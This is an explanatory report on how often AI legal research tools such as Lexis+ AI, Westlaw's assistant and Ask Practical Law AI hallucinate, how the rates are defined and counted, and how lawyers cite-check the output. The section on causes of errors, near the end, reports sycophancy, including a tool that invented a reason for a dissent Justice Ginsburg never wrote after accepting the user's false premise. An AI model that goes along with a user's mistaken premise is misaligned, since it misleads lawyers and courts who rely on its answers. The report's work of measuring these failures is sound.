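# Hallucination rates of AI legal research tools and whether lawyers catch the errors

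## What do AI legal research tools do, and what must a lawyer check?

AI legal research tools answer questions about the law in prose and cite cases, statutes and other legal sources. A lawyer might ask whether federal disability law requires an employer in Ohio to accommodate a worker whose disability makes commuting difficult, and receive a few paragraphs with links to court decisions. The tools combine a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, with a search of legal documents. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis, the two companies that have long dominated legal research in the United States, both launched one in late 2023. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) reports that both companies told customers that tying answers to a legal database would largely prevent hallucinations, meaning false statements and statements that their cited sources do not support.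 Courts had already seen the problem in 2023, when a New York lawyer faced sanctions for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented.

Lawyers therefore have to check the tools' output. Confirming that a case exists is only a small part of that work because of how legal arguments use sources.

### Authority, holdings and precedent

A lawyer who tells a judge what the law is must cite a source for it, called an authority. This may be a statute or a court rule, but in common-law countries such as the United States and England it is very often an earlier court decision, because judges there make law as they decide cases. A court that settles a question sets a precedent, and later courts build on it. Magesh and colleagues borrow the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's comparison of this process to a chain novel, in which each author adds a chapter to what the earlier ones wrote.

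Judges explain their decisions in written opinions, but only the holding, the court's decision on the point before it, counts as precedent. In the rest of the opinion, judges recount the facts, set out each side's arguments, discuss older cases and sometimes comment on matters they did not need to decide. In *Byrd v. State* (2023), for example, the Missouri Supreme Court described a state law that made it a misdemeanor to sleep or camp on state land without authorization, and then struck that law down. Someone who quoted the description and cited *Byrd* as support for it would be quoting a real case accurately but misstating Missouri law.

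A holding also binds only certain courts. The United States has a federal court system, and each state has its own. A state's highest court has the last word on that state's law, and the U.S. Supreme Court has the last word on federal law. Most federal appeals courts cover a group of states, called a circuit, and the circuits sometimes disagree about what the same federal statute means. A statement of law can therefore be right in California and wrong in Texas. A decision from another state or circuit may still persuade a judge, but the judge is free to reject it.

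A court's rank also matters within a territory. Trial courts follow the appeals court above them, and an appeals court can overrule itself. A federal appeals court normally hears a case in a panel of three judges, but a larger group of its judges, sitting "en banc", can rehear the case and replace the panel's decision. This happened in *Washington Legal Foundation v. Legal Foundation of Washington*, a dispute about the interest on pooled accounts in which lawyers hold clients' money. A Ninth Circuit panel held that using the interest for charity was automatically a "taking" of the clients' property under the Fifth Amendment. The en banc court overruled the panel and applied a test that depends on the circumstances. Only the en banc decision is law, although both came from the same court in the same dispute.

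Finally, courts sometimes overrule precedents. In 2022 the U.S. Supreme Court, in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, overruled *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* and with it the "undue burden" test that courts had applied to abortion restrictions. Every legal database still contains the unchanged text of *Casey* and the many decisions that describe its test. One of those decisions is *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, which, as Magesh and colleagues point out, is a real case that no court has overturned. A lawyer who relied on its account of *Casey* would be citing a real case for a rule that is no longer law.

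### From question to cited answer

A language model working alone answers using patterns it learned from a large body of text, without looking anything up. Magesh and colleagues call this the "closed-book" setting. Their example is a question about the year of *Brown v. Board of Education*, the school segregation case. Training data mention *Brown* so often that a model is likely to get the year right. For an obscure case, the data may contain little or nothing, but the model can still produce a realistic-looking year, and a reader can't tell from the wording that it is a guess.

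Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) makes this an open-book exercise by running a search before the model writes. The system converts the lawyer's question into a form that a search engine can use, which may be a set of keywords or an "embedding", a long list of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The search engine compares the question with the documents in a legal database and returns the closest matches, and the system may then filter these and extract the most relevant passages. It puts the passages in the model's prompt with the question. The model writes an answer from that material, and the product adds links to the source documents. In the *Brown* example, the system would look up the case by name and give the model its record, including the date, so the model would only have to copy the year correctly.

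Most legal questions are harder than that, and the tool can make mistakes at each step. Search engines of this kind largely measure how similar two texts are, but a legal source's value depends on other things, such as which court wrote it, when, and how the law has changed since. For example, California's supreme court allowed police to search a car without a warrant for a driver's identification papers in *Arturo D.*, then overruled that decision in *People v. Lopez*. Both opinions discuss the same facts in the same vocabulary, so both closely match a question about such searches. The model then has to work out from the passages which one governs. Its training data may also contain far more text about a general rule than about the exception that applies, and Magesh and colleagues warn that the model may follow its training over the retrieved passages. Sometimes no document in the database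 answers the question because no court has decided it.

Vendors have since moved beyond a single search. When Thomson Reuters introduced its Deep Research feature in August 2025, Mike Dahn, its head of Westlaw product management, told reporters that the company instructs AI agents to use Westlaw's own research tools (LawSites, *Thomson Reuters Launches CoCounsel Legal with Agentic AI and Deep Research Capabilities*, 2025). Those tools include Key Numbers, a topic index to case law, and KeyCite, which tracks what later courts have done to a case. LexisNexis's agents break a question into parts, plan the research and draw on several kinds of source, according to Pulse 2.0's *LexisNexis Expands Legal AI Capabilities With Next-Generation Protégé General AI Release*. An agent that looks up later treatment of *Arturo D.* might find *Lopez* even if the first search missed it. But a language model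 still writes the answer, and it can still misread the documents.

### The products in late 2026

Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a database of cases and statutes with editors' summaries, and Practical Law, a collection of guides written by lawyers. Its current assistant, CoCounsel Legal, draws on both. Thomson Reuters (2026) released a rebuilt version in the United States in August, using a software kit from the AI developer Anthropic, and said that one million professionals use CoCounsel. The first independent audit tested the company's earlier assistants, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI.

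LexisNexis launched its assistant as Lexis+ AI and renamed it Lexis+ with Protégé in February 2026. Protégé is the assistant within the wider Lexis+ platform. The company's product page, *Lexis+ with Protégé*, lists two configurations. Legal AI bases every response on LexisNexis sources, while General AI gives access to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. A lawyer who receives an answer from "Lexis" therefore needs to know which configuration produced it.

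Newer competitors include Harvey and Legora, which sell AI systems to law firms, and Clio, whose assistant Vincent searches a collection that Clio acquired with the legal publisher vLex. Four large AI developers, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft, each released a legal product between May and October 2026. Ambrogi (2026), in *Microsoft Launches Copilot for Legal*, observes that all four take much the same approach, combining legal skills or agents with connections to the specialist products that lawyers already use. This has made general chatbots and legal databases harder to tell apart. For example, a lawyer can now open Claude, Anthropic's assistant, and have CoCounsel Legal do research in Westlaw from there.

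| Maker | Assistant | Main legal sources | Service that tracks later treatment of a case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thomson Reuters | CoCounsel Legal | Westlaw, Practical Law | KeyCite |
| LexisNexis | Lexis+ with Protégé | LexisNexis cases, statutes and commentary | Shepard's |
| Clio | Vincent | Clio Library | Clio's US Case Citator |

In a 2026 survey by the State Bar of Texas, *Texas Attorneys' AI Use More Than Doubled Since 2024* (2026), 62% of attorneys reported using AI, up from 30% two years earlier, and legal research was the most common purpose. Among those users, 63% used ChatGPT and 30% used Westlaw or CoCounsel, the most popular legal tools. Law firms also favor a general-purpose product. *Which AI Product Is Most Popular Among Law Firms?* (Ambrogi, 2026) reports that in an International Legal Technology Association survey of more than 500 firms, 76% were using or exploring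 Microsoft 365 Copilot, compared with 44% for CoCounsel, 43% for Harvey and 26% for Lexis+ AI. Much legal work therefore goes through general-purpose products, and whether those search a proper legal database depends on what the firm has connected to them.

### The five checks

A lawyer who signs a court filing is responsible for its contents, whatever tool helped write it. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) describes how the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit applied that rule in *United States v. Farris* in April 2026. The lawyer's brief, prepared with CoCounsel, cited real cases but contained false quotations.

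Lawyers call the work of confirming citations a cite-check. A full one asks whether the source exists, whether any quotation is exact, whether the holding supports the point, whether the case is still good law, and whether it applies in the court that will read the filing. Suppose a brief contains this statement, adapted from an example that Magesh and colleagues give of a correct and properly supported answer:

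> Same-sex couples have a constitutional right to marry. *Obergefell v. Hodges*, 576 U.S. 644 (2015).

In the citation *Obergefell v. Hodges*, 576 U.S. 644 (2015), *Obergefell* and *Hodges* are the parties, 576 is the volume, "U.S." stands for the official reports of the U.S. Supreme Court, 644 is the page on which the case begins, and 2015 is the year of the decision. To confirm that the source exists, the lawyer looks up that volume and page and checks that *Obergefell* is there. This takes seconds and catches fabricated sources, since an invented citation leads to nothing or to an unrelated case.

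If the sample sentence contained a quotation, the lawyer would have to find the quoted words in the opinion, compare them letter by letter and note who wrote them. Four justices dissented in *Obergefell*, and their dissents appear in the same volume as the majority opinion, so an accurate quotation from a dissent could contradict what the Court decided.

To check that a case supports the sentence citing it, a lawyer has to read the opinion and compare its holding with that sentence. *Obergefell* held that the Constitution guarantees same-sex couples the right to marry, which matches the sentence in the brief. In a companion example, Magesh and colleagues cite *Miranda v. Arizona*, 384 U.S. 436 (1966), for the same sentence. The sentence is still true, the case is real and the link opens, but *Miranda* is about police questioning, not marriage. Few lawyers would miss this error because *Miranda*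 is famous, but if the two cases were unfamiliar and on the same subject, only someone who read the opinion would notice.

To check whether a case is still good law, lawyers use a citator, a service that lists later decisions citing the case and signals how they treated it. *Redline comparison for AI legal research at small US law firms*, a guide by Ju that Thomson Reuters publishes, explains the colored flags used by the citator KeyCite. A yellow flag means that later decisions have treated the case negatively without reversing or overruling it. A red flag means that at least one of its points is no longer good law, and a striped red flag means that a court has overruled it in part. For *Obergefell*, the lawyer would look for a later decision overruling it, as *Dobbs* overruled *Casey*. Because an opinion may decide several points, a red flag can concern one that the brief never relies on,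 and the lawyer has to read the later case to find out. A problem like the one with *Reynolds* is harder to see because the court overruled a different case. KeyCite has a separate warning for cases that may have lost their force by implication.

A lawyer must check whether a cited case applies in the court hearing the dispute and whether its facts fit. *Obergefell* is a U.S. Supreme Court decision on the federal Constitution, so every court in the country must follow it on the constitutional question it decided. A federal judge in Texas could disregard a Ninth Circuit decision. *Obergefell* concerned what state governments may do, so a brief about a private company's duties would need further authority to connect the two.

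*Obergefell* is easy to check on nearly every count because it is famous, recent and broad. A typical brief cites many decisions that the lawyer has never read, and the slowest checks, on support and fit, require someone who understands the relevant law. Vendors have begun to sell software for parts of this work. In May 2026 LexisNexis (2026) introduced markers, under the name Shepard's Verify, that confirmed only that a cited authority exists and that a user can retrieve it. By the end of October, a company announcement published by Legal Futures, *As lawyers face AI switching overload* (2026), described a wider product that also helps lawyers assess quotations, a case's status and whether the case supports the point. Thomson Reuters' *CoCounsel Legal* (2026) describes a similar product, Deep Research Verify, which places a passage from the source next to each assertion in a research report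 and flags assertions that may lack support. The lawyer still has to read the passage and decide whether it supports the assertion.

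## What counts as a hallucination, and how is the rate calculated?

A claim that an AI legal research tool hallucinates 20% of the time may mean that it invents cases or that it makes false statements of any kind. The 20% may be a share of questions, answers or individual statements. Vendors and researchers define and count hallucinations differently, so many published figures can't be compared directly.

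### Correct answers and grounded answers

Magesh and colleagues grade each answer in two steps. They first label it correct, incorrect, or a refusal. An answer is incorrect if it contains any false information, and correct if it is true and relevant, even if it covers only part of the question. It is a refusal if the tool declines to answer or says something irrelevant.

The second step applies only to correct answers and checks their sources. A correct answer is grounded if its key statements cite legal sources that support them and apply to the question. It is misgrounded if the cited sources do not support those statements or do not apply, and ungrounded if the key statements have no citation. An answer counts as a hallucination if it is incorrect or misgrounded.

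Their example question is whether the U.S. Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage:

| Answer | Grade | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes, citing *Obergefell v. Hodges* | Correct and grounded | Accurate |
| Yes, citing *Miranda v. Arizona* | Correct and misgrounded | Hallucination |
| Yes, with no citation | Correct and ungrounded | Incomplete |
| No, there is no such right | Incorrect | Hallucination |
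| "I cannot answer that question" | Refusal | Incomplete |

The second and third answers make the same true statement, but only the second counts as a hallucination. Its citation to *Miranda* could mislead a lawyer into thinking they have an authority, whereas a lawyer who gets the answer without a citation knows they still have to find one.

Computer scientists use "grounded" differently, to describe an answer that sticks to the documents the search returned, whether or not those were the right documents. If a lawyer asks about Texas law and the tool faithfully summarizes a California decision that the search returned, a computer scientist could call the answer grounded, while Magesh and colleagues would call it misgrounded.

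Their scheme has some limitations. A long answer with one wrong detail counts the same as an answer that is wrong throughout. A citation to an overruled case makes an answer misgrounded, although they acknowledge that such a case might still help a lawyer start their research.

The rate also depends on whether refusals are counted. Suppose a tool receives 100 questions, declines 60 and hallucinates in 20 of the 40 answers it gives. Its hallucination rate is 20% of questions but 50% of answers. Magesh and colleagues report both figures, because a tool could otherwise look reliable just by answering few questions.

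### The "hallucination-free" promise

When LexisNexis launched Lexis+ AI in October 2023, it advertised "hallucination-free linked legal citations". In the same press release, it said only that the product "minimizes the risk of invented content, or hallucinations" in the answers themselves. Readers could easily miss the difference. LawSites' *LexisNexis Rolls Out Lexis+ AI for General Availability* (2023) ran under a headline with the much broader promise of "hallucination-free answers to legal questions".

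In *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*, its reply to the audit by Magesh and colleagues, LexisNexis said it had not promised perfection, only that all linked citations were hallucination-free. It told users to review any citation without a link. Jeff Pfeifer, a LexisNexis product chief, told Legal Dive that "linked" means the user can review the reference through a hyperlink. Read this way, the promise covers only the first of the five checks in a cite-check, whether the source exists.

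An AI tool can cite a real case and still give a wrong answer. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. The tool named *Luther v. Locke*, a 2010 decision from a federal trial court in Virginia, and gave its citation. The case is real, so a lawyer who looked it up would find it. But Judge Brinkema wrote the opinion, and it was hardly notable, since the court did not publish it and only one decision outside the dispute has ever cited it. The answer also described the case as an appeal from a decision by a Judge Ellis, which fits badly with the claim that Wilgarten wrote it. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the search matched the wrong words, because the plaintiff was named William Luther and the short order used the word "judge" nine times.

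Magesh and colleagues classify the answer as a hallucination because it is incorrect, but it meets the narrow promise because the citation is real. They point out that a tool could cite *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question and still meet that standard.

A positive citator signal next to a cited case does not guarantee that the answer is correct. Lexis+ AI gave the overruled "undue burden" test as current law and cited *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, with a positive Shepard's symbol next to the case.

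Thomson Reuters was no more consistent. According to Magesh and colleagues, one of its executives seemed to use "hallucination" only for invented cases, statutes and regulations, while another defined hallucinations as responses that sound plausible but are completely false. An executive said in early 2024 that RAG reduced hallucinations in the company's Westlaw assistant "to nearly zero", but nobody outside the company could test that claim without a definition.

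Vendors have since softened their claims about hallucinations. Damien Charlotin, who tracks AI errors in court filings, compared old and current versions of their web pages in LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors*. LexisNexis had changed the title of a 2024 blog post from "Hallucination-Free" to "Trustworthy" linked citations and removed its opening paragraph. An attorney who had already quoted that paragraph to a U.S. court to explain relying on the tool was fined $3,500. Thomson Reuters switched to talking about reducing hallucinations, and vLex, the maker of Vincent, dropped a heading about safeguarding against them. Charlotin also found that the main vendors had been somewhat more careful from the start than expected, with little evidence that Harvey had ever promised hallucination-free answers. A later LexisNexis page, *Legal AI Citation Integrity*,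 describes citations as "real, verifiable, and linked", which is close to what the company could have defended from the start.

### Counting answers and counting claims

Even researchers who agree on a definition can calculate the rate in two common ways. An answer-level rate is the share of answers that contain at least one hallucinated claim. A claim-level rate is the share of individual factual claims that are hallucinated. Suppose a tool gives ten answers of ten claims each, and three of the 100 claims are hallucinated. The claim-level rate is 3%. The answer-level rate is 30% if the three claims are in different answers and 10% if they are all in one.

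Simple probability links the two rates. If each claim has a probability *p* of being false, it has a probability 1 − *p* of being true. If an answer contains *n* claims and errors occur independently of each other, the chance that all of them are true is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance of at least one false claim is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If 2% of claims are wrong, about 18% of ten-claim answers and 45% of thirty-claim answers would contain at least one error. Longer answers therefore look worse when the rate is the share of answers with an error, even if each claim is just as reliable.

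Claim-level hallucination rates can't be compared directly with answer-level rates, because one answer can contain many claims. Harvey's *BigLaw Bench Hallucinations* reported that the company's assistant hallucinated in about one in 500 claims, or 0.2%. Magesh and colleagues found answer-level rates of 17% to 33% for Lexis and Westlaw products. If errors were independent, a 0.2% claim-level rate would put at least one hallucination in about 18% of 100-claim documents. Harvey may well have had the better product, but these figures can't show it, since the company also used its own definition of hallucination and its own tasks.

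The number of claims can also rise while the error rate per claim falls. *Legal Hallucination*, which tested eight generations of ChatGPT models on 92 legal drafting prompts, found that newer models put more citations in each document. If a new model halves the error rate per claim but produces twice as many claims per document, the chance that a document contains an error hardly changes, and the lawyer has twice as many to check.

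### How well the formula fits real systems

*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) measured both rates for eight RAG systems. The systems were research prototypes, so their error rates don't show how often a commercial product fails, but they can be used to test the formula.

Each system paired one of two search methods with one of four language models. BM25, the older search method, ranks passages by the words they share with the question, while E5 compares embeddings. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5 and two smaller models that anyone can download, Llama 3.1 8B and Mixtral 8x7B. Even GPT-5 is well behind the best models of late 2026.

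The 317 questions came from a benchmark that the same team describes in *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law* (2026). There were 149 questions in English about the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, and 168 in French about Luxembourg's civil code. GPT-4 wrote the questions and reference answers from the text of the laws, and a legal expert reviewed them. For each question, the system retrieved ten passages and its model wrote an answer. RefChecker, a program that also runs on GPT-4, split the answer into claims and compared them with the reference answer and the passages. A claim counted as hallucinated if neither supported it.

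This definition is closer to what computer scientists mean by grounding than to what lawyers mean. A claim that faithfully repeats a passage about the wrong provision would not count as hallucinated, although Magesh and colleagues would count it. The choice of definition greatly affects the measured rate. For the system that combined BM25 with GPT-5, the reference answer did not support about half of the claims about the GDPR. The retrieved passages supported most of these, which left a claim-level hallucination rate of only 1.5%. Many of the claims supported only by the passages may have been true details that a short reference answer left out, so neither figure is the real error rate.

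By this measure, claim-level rates ranged from 1.2% to 17.9%, and answer-level rates from 8.3% to 48.3%. The table compares some observed answer-level rates with those the formula predicts from each system's average claim-level rate and number of claims.

| System | Law | Claims per answer | Claim-level rate | Predicted answer-level rate | Observed answer-level rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
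| E5 + GPT-4 | GDPR | 6.9 | 3.0% | 19% | 20.1% |
| BM25 + GPT-4 | GDPR | 13.5 | 2.9% | 33% | 30.9% |
| BM25 + GPT-5 | GDPR | 17.9 | 1.5% | 24% | 20.1% |
| E5 + Llama | GDPR | 9.2 | 9.5% | 60% | 48.3% |
| BM25 + Llama | Civil code | 6.1 | 17.9% | 70% | 45.8% |

The first two systems used the same model and had almost the same claim-level rate, but the second wrote answers about twice as long and had an error in 31% of them, compared with 20% for the first. GPT-5 with BM25 had half the first system's claim-level rate but matched its answer-level rate, because its answers were more than twice as long. Someone who saw only the answer-level rates would think GPT-5 with BM25 and the first system were equally reliable per claim.

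The formula greatly overestimates the rate for Llama on the civil code because it assumes errors are independent, and Llama's errors clustered in some of the answers. All 154 unsupported claims that RefChecker found were in 77 of the 168 answers, an average of two each. This clustering explains most of the gap between the predicted 70% and the observed 45.8%, and differences in answer length explain a few percentage points.

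The errors clustered partly by type of question. The benchmark has questions suited to legal experts, civil officers and ordinary citizens. Llama with BM25 had an error in 26% of its answers to the experts' civil code questions, compared with 72% for the officers' questions and 80% for the citizens'.

Poor search results are a likely cause, since a model given the wrong passages has little to support its answer. Differences in search results also complicate the comparison between models. BM25 should return the same passages whichever model writes the answer. Yet on the civil code, the passages supported about 65% of the claims in the reference answers when Llama or Mixtral wrote the answer, and about 90% when GPT-4 or GPT-5 did. The GPT models seem to have had better passages, so the choice of model can't fully explain their much lower error rates on the civil code.

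RefChecker, the automated checker, split answers into valid claims about 98% of the time, but it was poor at recognizing claims that contradict their source. When Das and colleagues compared its labels with an expert's, it caught one of seven contradictions in the GDPR sample and eight of 24 in the civil code sample. The team's separate count of contradicted claims is therefore too unreliable to use.

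### False premises and questions written by an expert

Some of the questions contain a false premise, which the answer should correct. One asks how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments and safeguards to a public registry. The GDPR has no such requirement, but many of the systems answered as if it did. The benchmark has only 13 of these questions, so the rates vary widely. Mixtral with BM25 had an error in all five of its answers to the false-premise questions about the civil code, while GPT-5 with BM25 had none.

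Das and colleagues then ran six of the systems, leaving out the two that used Mixtral, on 142 new questions written by an outside legal expert, half on the GDPR and half on the civil code. This set had many more false premises. On the GDPR, all six systems did worse on false-premise questions than on general research questions. Llama with BM25, for example, made errors in 54% of its answers to false-premise questions and 34% of its answers to general ones. On the civil code, only four systems did worse on false-premise questions.

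The new questions broadly reproduced the main results, as the paper concludes, since the GPT systems generally did better than the Llama systems. But the ranking of the systems changed, although the paper describes it as consistent. GPT-5 with BM25 had the lowest answer-level rate on the benchmark's civil code questions, at 8.3%, but its rate rose to 33.8% on the expert's questions, the same as Llama with E5. GPT-4 with E5 had the lowest rates on the new questions for both laws, at 4.2% on the GDPR and 8.5% on the civil code.

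On the GDPR, the claim-level rate for GPT-5 with BM25 rose from 1.5% to 7.2% on the expert's questions, but its answer-level rate rose only from 20.1% to 22.5%. Its answers to those questions were much shorter, with about five claims instead of 18.

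## How often were Lexis and Westlaw tools wrong in the 2024 audit?

The first systematic measurements of legal hallucination covered general chatbots. In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) asked four chatbots direct questions about a random sample of federal court cases, such as whether a case existed or what it held. ChatGPT 4 hallucinated 58% of the time and Meta's Llama 2 88%. The chatbots did better on recent and prominent cases, but they often accepted false assumptions in the questions, and their confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. They had no access to a legal database, so these rates don't show how much one would help.

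In the spring of 2024, Magesh and colleagues put 202 legal questions to three commercial tools (Lexis+ AI, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI) and to GPT-4 without search. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on 17% of the questions, Westlaw on 33% and GPT-4 on 43%. The vendors have since replaced all three products.

### The questions and the grading

The researchers wrote or adapted most of the questions and took 40 word for word from existing collections. They sorted the questions into four groups.

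| Group | Questions | What they covered | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General legal research | 80 | Established rules and doctrines, practice questions for the bar exam, how one Supreme Court case treated another | What are the four fair use factors? |
| Jurisdiction or time | 70 | Issues that divide the circuits, recent changes in the law, local court rules, questions the Supreme Court has decided | Can private parties in the Eighth Circuit sue under Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act? |
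| False premise | 22 | Requests that assume something untrue about the law | Find a case that makes it theft to absorb sunlight meant for someone's solar panels |
| Factual recall | 30 | The author, year or citation of a case | What year did the court decide *Riley v. Albany Savings Bank*? |

The researchers registered their list of questions publicly on March 22, 2024, before testing the tools on it. This kept them from dropping questions the tools handled well or adding ones they had already seen a tool get wrong. The one exception was a question about abortion law that they had tried beforehand. They also reworded a few questions after registering them, but leaving those out lowers the commercial tools' rates by only one or two percentage points.

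The team pasted each question into each product by hand, starting a new conversation every time, because LexisNexis's terms of service prohibit automated access and the other tools had similar restrictions. The team gave GPT-4 an extra instruction to answer precisely, cite cases and avoid hedging unless absolutely necessary. This made its answers look more like those of the legal tools, but it may also have led GPT-4 to answer some questions it would otherwise have declined, which would raise its hallucination rate.

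People with legal expertise then graded every answer by hand. Magesh and colleagues rejected automated grading because language models of the time couldn't reliably distinguish a holding from a passing remark. Many of the errors also couldn't be found by reading the cited document, because a different case had replaced the one cited.

Three graders shared the work. A fourth, who had only the written instructions and hadn't seen the others' grades, regraded a sample of 48 answers as accurate, incomplete or hallucinated. The fourth grader agreed with the original grade on 41 of them, or 85.4%. Some of that agreement would have happened by luck, and a statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

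kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when graders agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. The audit's kappa was 0.77, which implies that the graders would have agreed on about 37% of answers by chance. A kappa of 0.77 is substantial agreement for work that involves legal judgment, but the graders still disagreed on about one answer in seven, so a gap of two or three percentage points between tools would mean little.

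### Rates per question and per answer

Lexis+ AI was by far the most accurate tool. The last column of the table excludes incomplete answers and shows how often the rest contained a hallucination.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, among answers given |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
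| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 63% | 17% | 46% |
| GPT-4, no search | 49% | 8% | 43% | 47% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI have the same headline rate because each hallucinated on 34 questions. But Lexis+ AI answered 165 questions, while Ask Practical Law AI answered only 74 and declined the rest, which lowered its headline rate. About 46% of the answers Ask Practical Law AI gave contained a hallucination, compared with about 21% for Lexis+ AI.

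Ask Practical Law AI declined to answer so often because it searched only Practical Law's guides and articles, not cases and statutes. It gave no usable answer to any of the 20 questions about how one Supreme Court case treated another.

The rate among answers given also compares the tools on different sets of questions, because each tool declined different ones. "Incomplete" includes some correct answers that lacked a citation, and counting those as answers would lower the rates somewhat. Even so, Lexis+ AI's rate is clearly lower than those of the other three tools, which are too close to separate with samples of this size. Magesh and colleagues conclude that the answers Westlaw and Ask Practical Law AI gave were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

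The paper's counts by question type show where a legal database helped. Each share is out of all questions of that type, including those a tool declined to answer.

| Group | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI | GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General legal research | 20% | 34% | 14% | 43% |
| Jurisdiction or time | 19% | 41% | 26% | 49% |
| False premise | 18% | 23% | 5% | 9% |
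| Factual recall | 3% | 17% | 13% | 57% |

The database made the most difference on factual recall. GPT-4 got the author of an opinion wrong nine times out of ten, while Lexis+ AI and Westlaw never did, largely because they left questions unanswered. Westlaw gave incomplete answers to 23 of the 30 factual questions and Lexis+ AI to 14, although a case's year and author are among the simplest things to look up in a legal database.

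On the 22 questions with false premises, GPT-4 made two errors, Lexis+ AI four and Westlaw five. These numbers are too small to rank the tools, but there is no sign that searching a database helped. Two of Lexis+ AI's errors were on the two questions about the fictional Judge Wilgarten. Lexis+ AI and Westlaw did no worse on false premises than on general research, unlike the prototypes that Das and colleagues tested on the GDPR. Lexis+ AI handled some of them very well. When asked whether a six-year time limit applied to certain retaliation claims under the False Claims Act, it explained that the question was based on a mistake and cited the section that Congress had since amended.

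Westlaw also wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI and 175 for Ask Practical Law AI. The formula that links claim-level and answer-level rates gives a rough estimate of the effect of length. If Westlaw had been as reliable per word as Lexis, its longer answers would have raised the hallucination rate among answers given from 21% to about 31%. Westlaw's actual rate was 44%, so length explains less than half of the gap. Ask Practical Law AI had the shortest answers but did no better than Westlaw on this measure.

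### Four errors in detail

*Robers v. United States* (2014) concerned how much a man convicted of mortgage fraud had to repay. The law reduces that amount by the value of any property the victim gets back. Westlaw attributed to *Robers* the rule that a lender who receives the collateral for a fraudulent loan has got back part of the loan money. The Supreme Court had held the opposite, because the "property" was the money the banks lost, not the collateral. A defense lawyer who used the answer would have cited the Court for an argument it had rejected.

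Four of the ten Westlaw errors printed in the paper reverse a holding in this way. In two of them, *Doo v. Packwood* and *Chizmar v. Mackie*, the answer presented a trial court's ruling as the law even though the higher court had reversed it in the cited opinion. Appeals courts usually describe the ruling under review before deciding whether it was right, so a search can find the correct case and still return a passage stating the losing view.

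The invented bankruptcy rule came from a question about whether the deadlines for objecting to a court's cancellation of someone's debts are "jurisdictional", meaning that a court has no power to excuse a late objection. Westlaw's tool answered that they are, citing a paragraph of Rule 4007 of the Federal Rules of Bankruptcy Procedure. The rule has no such paragraph, and in *Kontrick v. Ryan* (2004) the Supreme Court held that closely related deadlines are not jurisdictional. Magesh and colleagues think the statement came from a 1996 bankruptcy court decision that the search had returned. If so, the model presented an old and probably outdated remark by one court as the text of a national rule. A lawyer could have found the mistake by reading Rule 4007, but not just by confirming that the rule exists.

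Lexis+ AI made a different mistake with *Arturo D.*, the overruled California decision on car searches. It described the decision as current law and cited *People v. Lopez*, the case that overruled it, as support. A lawyer doing a quick cite-check could miss this error because *Lopez* is a real case on the right subject from the state's highest court, and, as with *Reynolds*, running the cited case through a citator would not reveal the problem. The lawyer would have to read *Lopez* or look up *Arturo D.* separately.

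Westlaw wrongly reported that the court in *Bragg v. Linden Research*, a dispute about the virtual world Second Life, recognized participants' full intellectual property rights in the digital content they created. The passage it cited describes an announcement by the defendant, Linden, which runs Second Life. The court was recounting the background and took no position of its own. The search had found the right passage, but the model attributed Linden's announcement to the court.

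Some errors were much easier to spot. One Westlaw answer stated that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed a U.S. Supreme Court decision on federal law. The Nebraska case didn't mention that decision, and any American lawyer would know that a state court can't reverse the U.S. Supreme Court.

### Causes of the errors

Each tool listed the documents its search had returned, though not the exact passages the model received. Magesh and colleagues could often infer what had gone wrong by comparing these documents with the answer. They named four causes, and an error could have more than one, so the columns do not add up to 100%.

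| Cause, as a share of each tool's hallucinations | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Naive retrieval | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Inapplicable authority | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Reasoning error | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Sycophancy | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Naive retrieval means the search missed the most relevant sources. When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact by people accused of crimes, Lexis+ AI relied on a source about "moral turpitude", an unrelated legal term with similar wording. Ask Practical Law AI was given a bar exam question about whether a court should dismiss a lawsuit over a death in a plane crash, and it found material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases. The question was about negligence, which the tool needed to identify before it searched.

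Inapplicable authority means the tool relied on a source that does not govern the question because it comes from the wrong court, concerns the wrong statute or is no longer good law. When asked about deadlines under a bankruptcy rule, Lexis+ AI described a case about deadlines in tax court. The researchers couldn't tell whether the model had received a misleading excerpt or ignored a clear one.

A reasoning error is a failure to draw the right conclusion from the text, as in *Bragg*. Ask Practical Law AI made one when it presented the "undue burden" test for abortion restrictions as current law. The three articles it cited all discussed the end of that test, and one had "Overturning of Roe v. Wade" in its title.

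Sycophancy, the tendency of a language model to agree with a user who is mistaken, caused very few errors in the audit. It did appear in a trial run that the researchers left out of the results. They asked Ask Practical Law AI why Justice Ginsburg had dissented in *Obergefell*, although she had joined the majority. The tool replied that she dissented because of her views on imported copyrighted works, which have nothing to do with the case.

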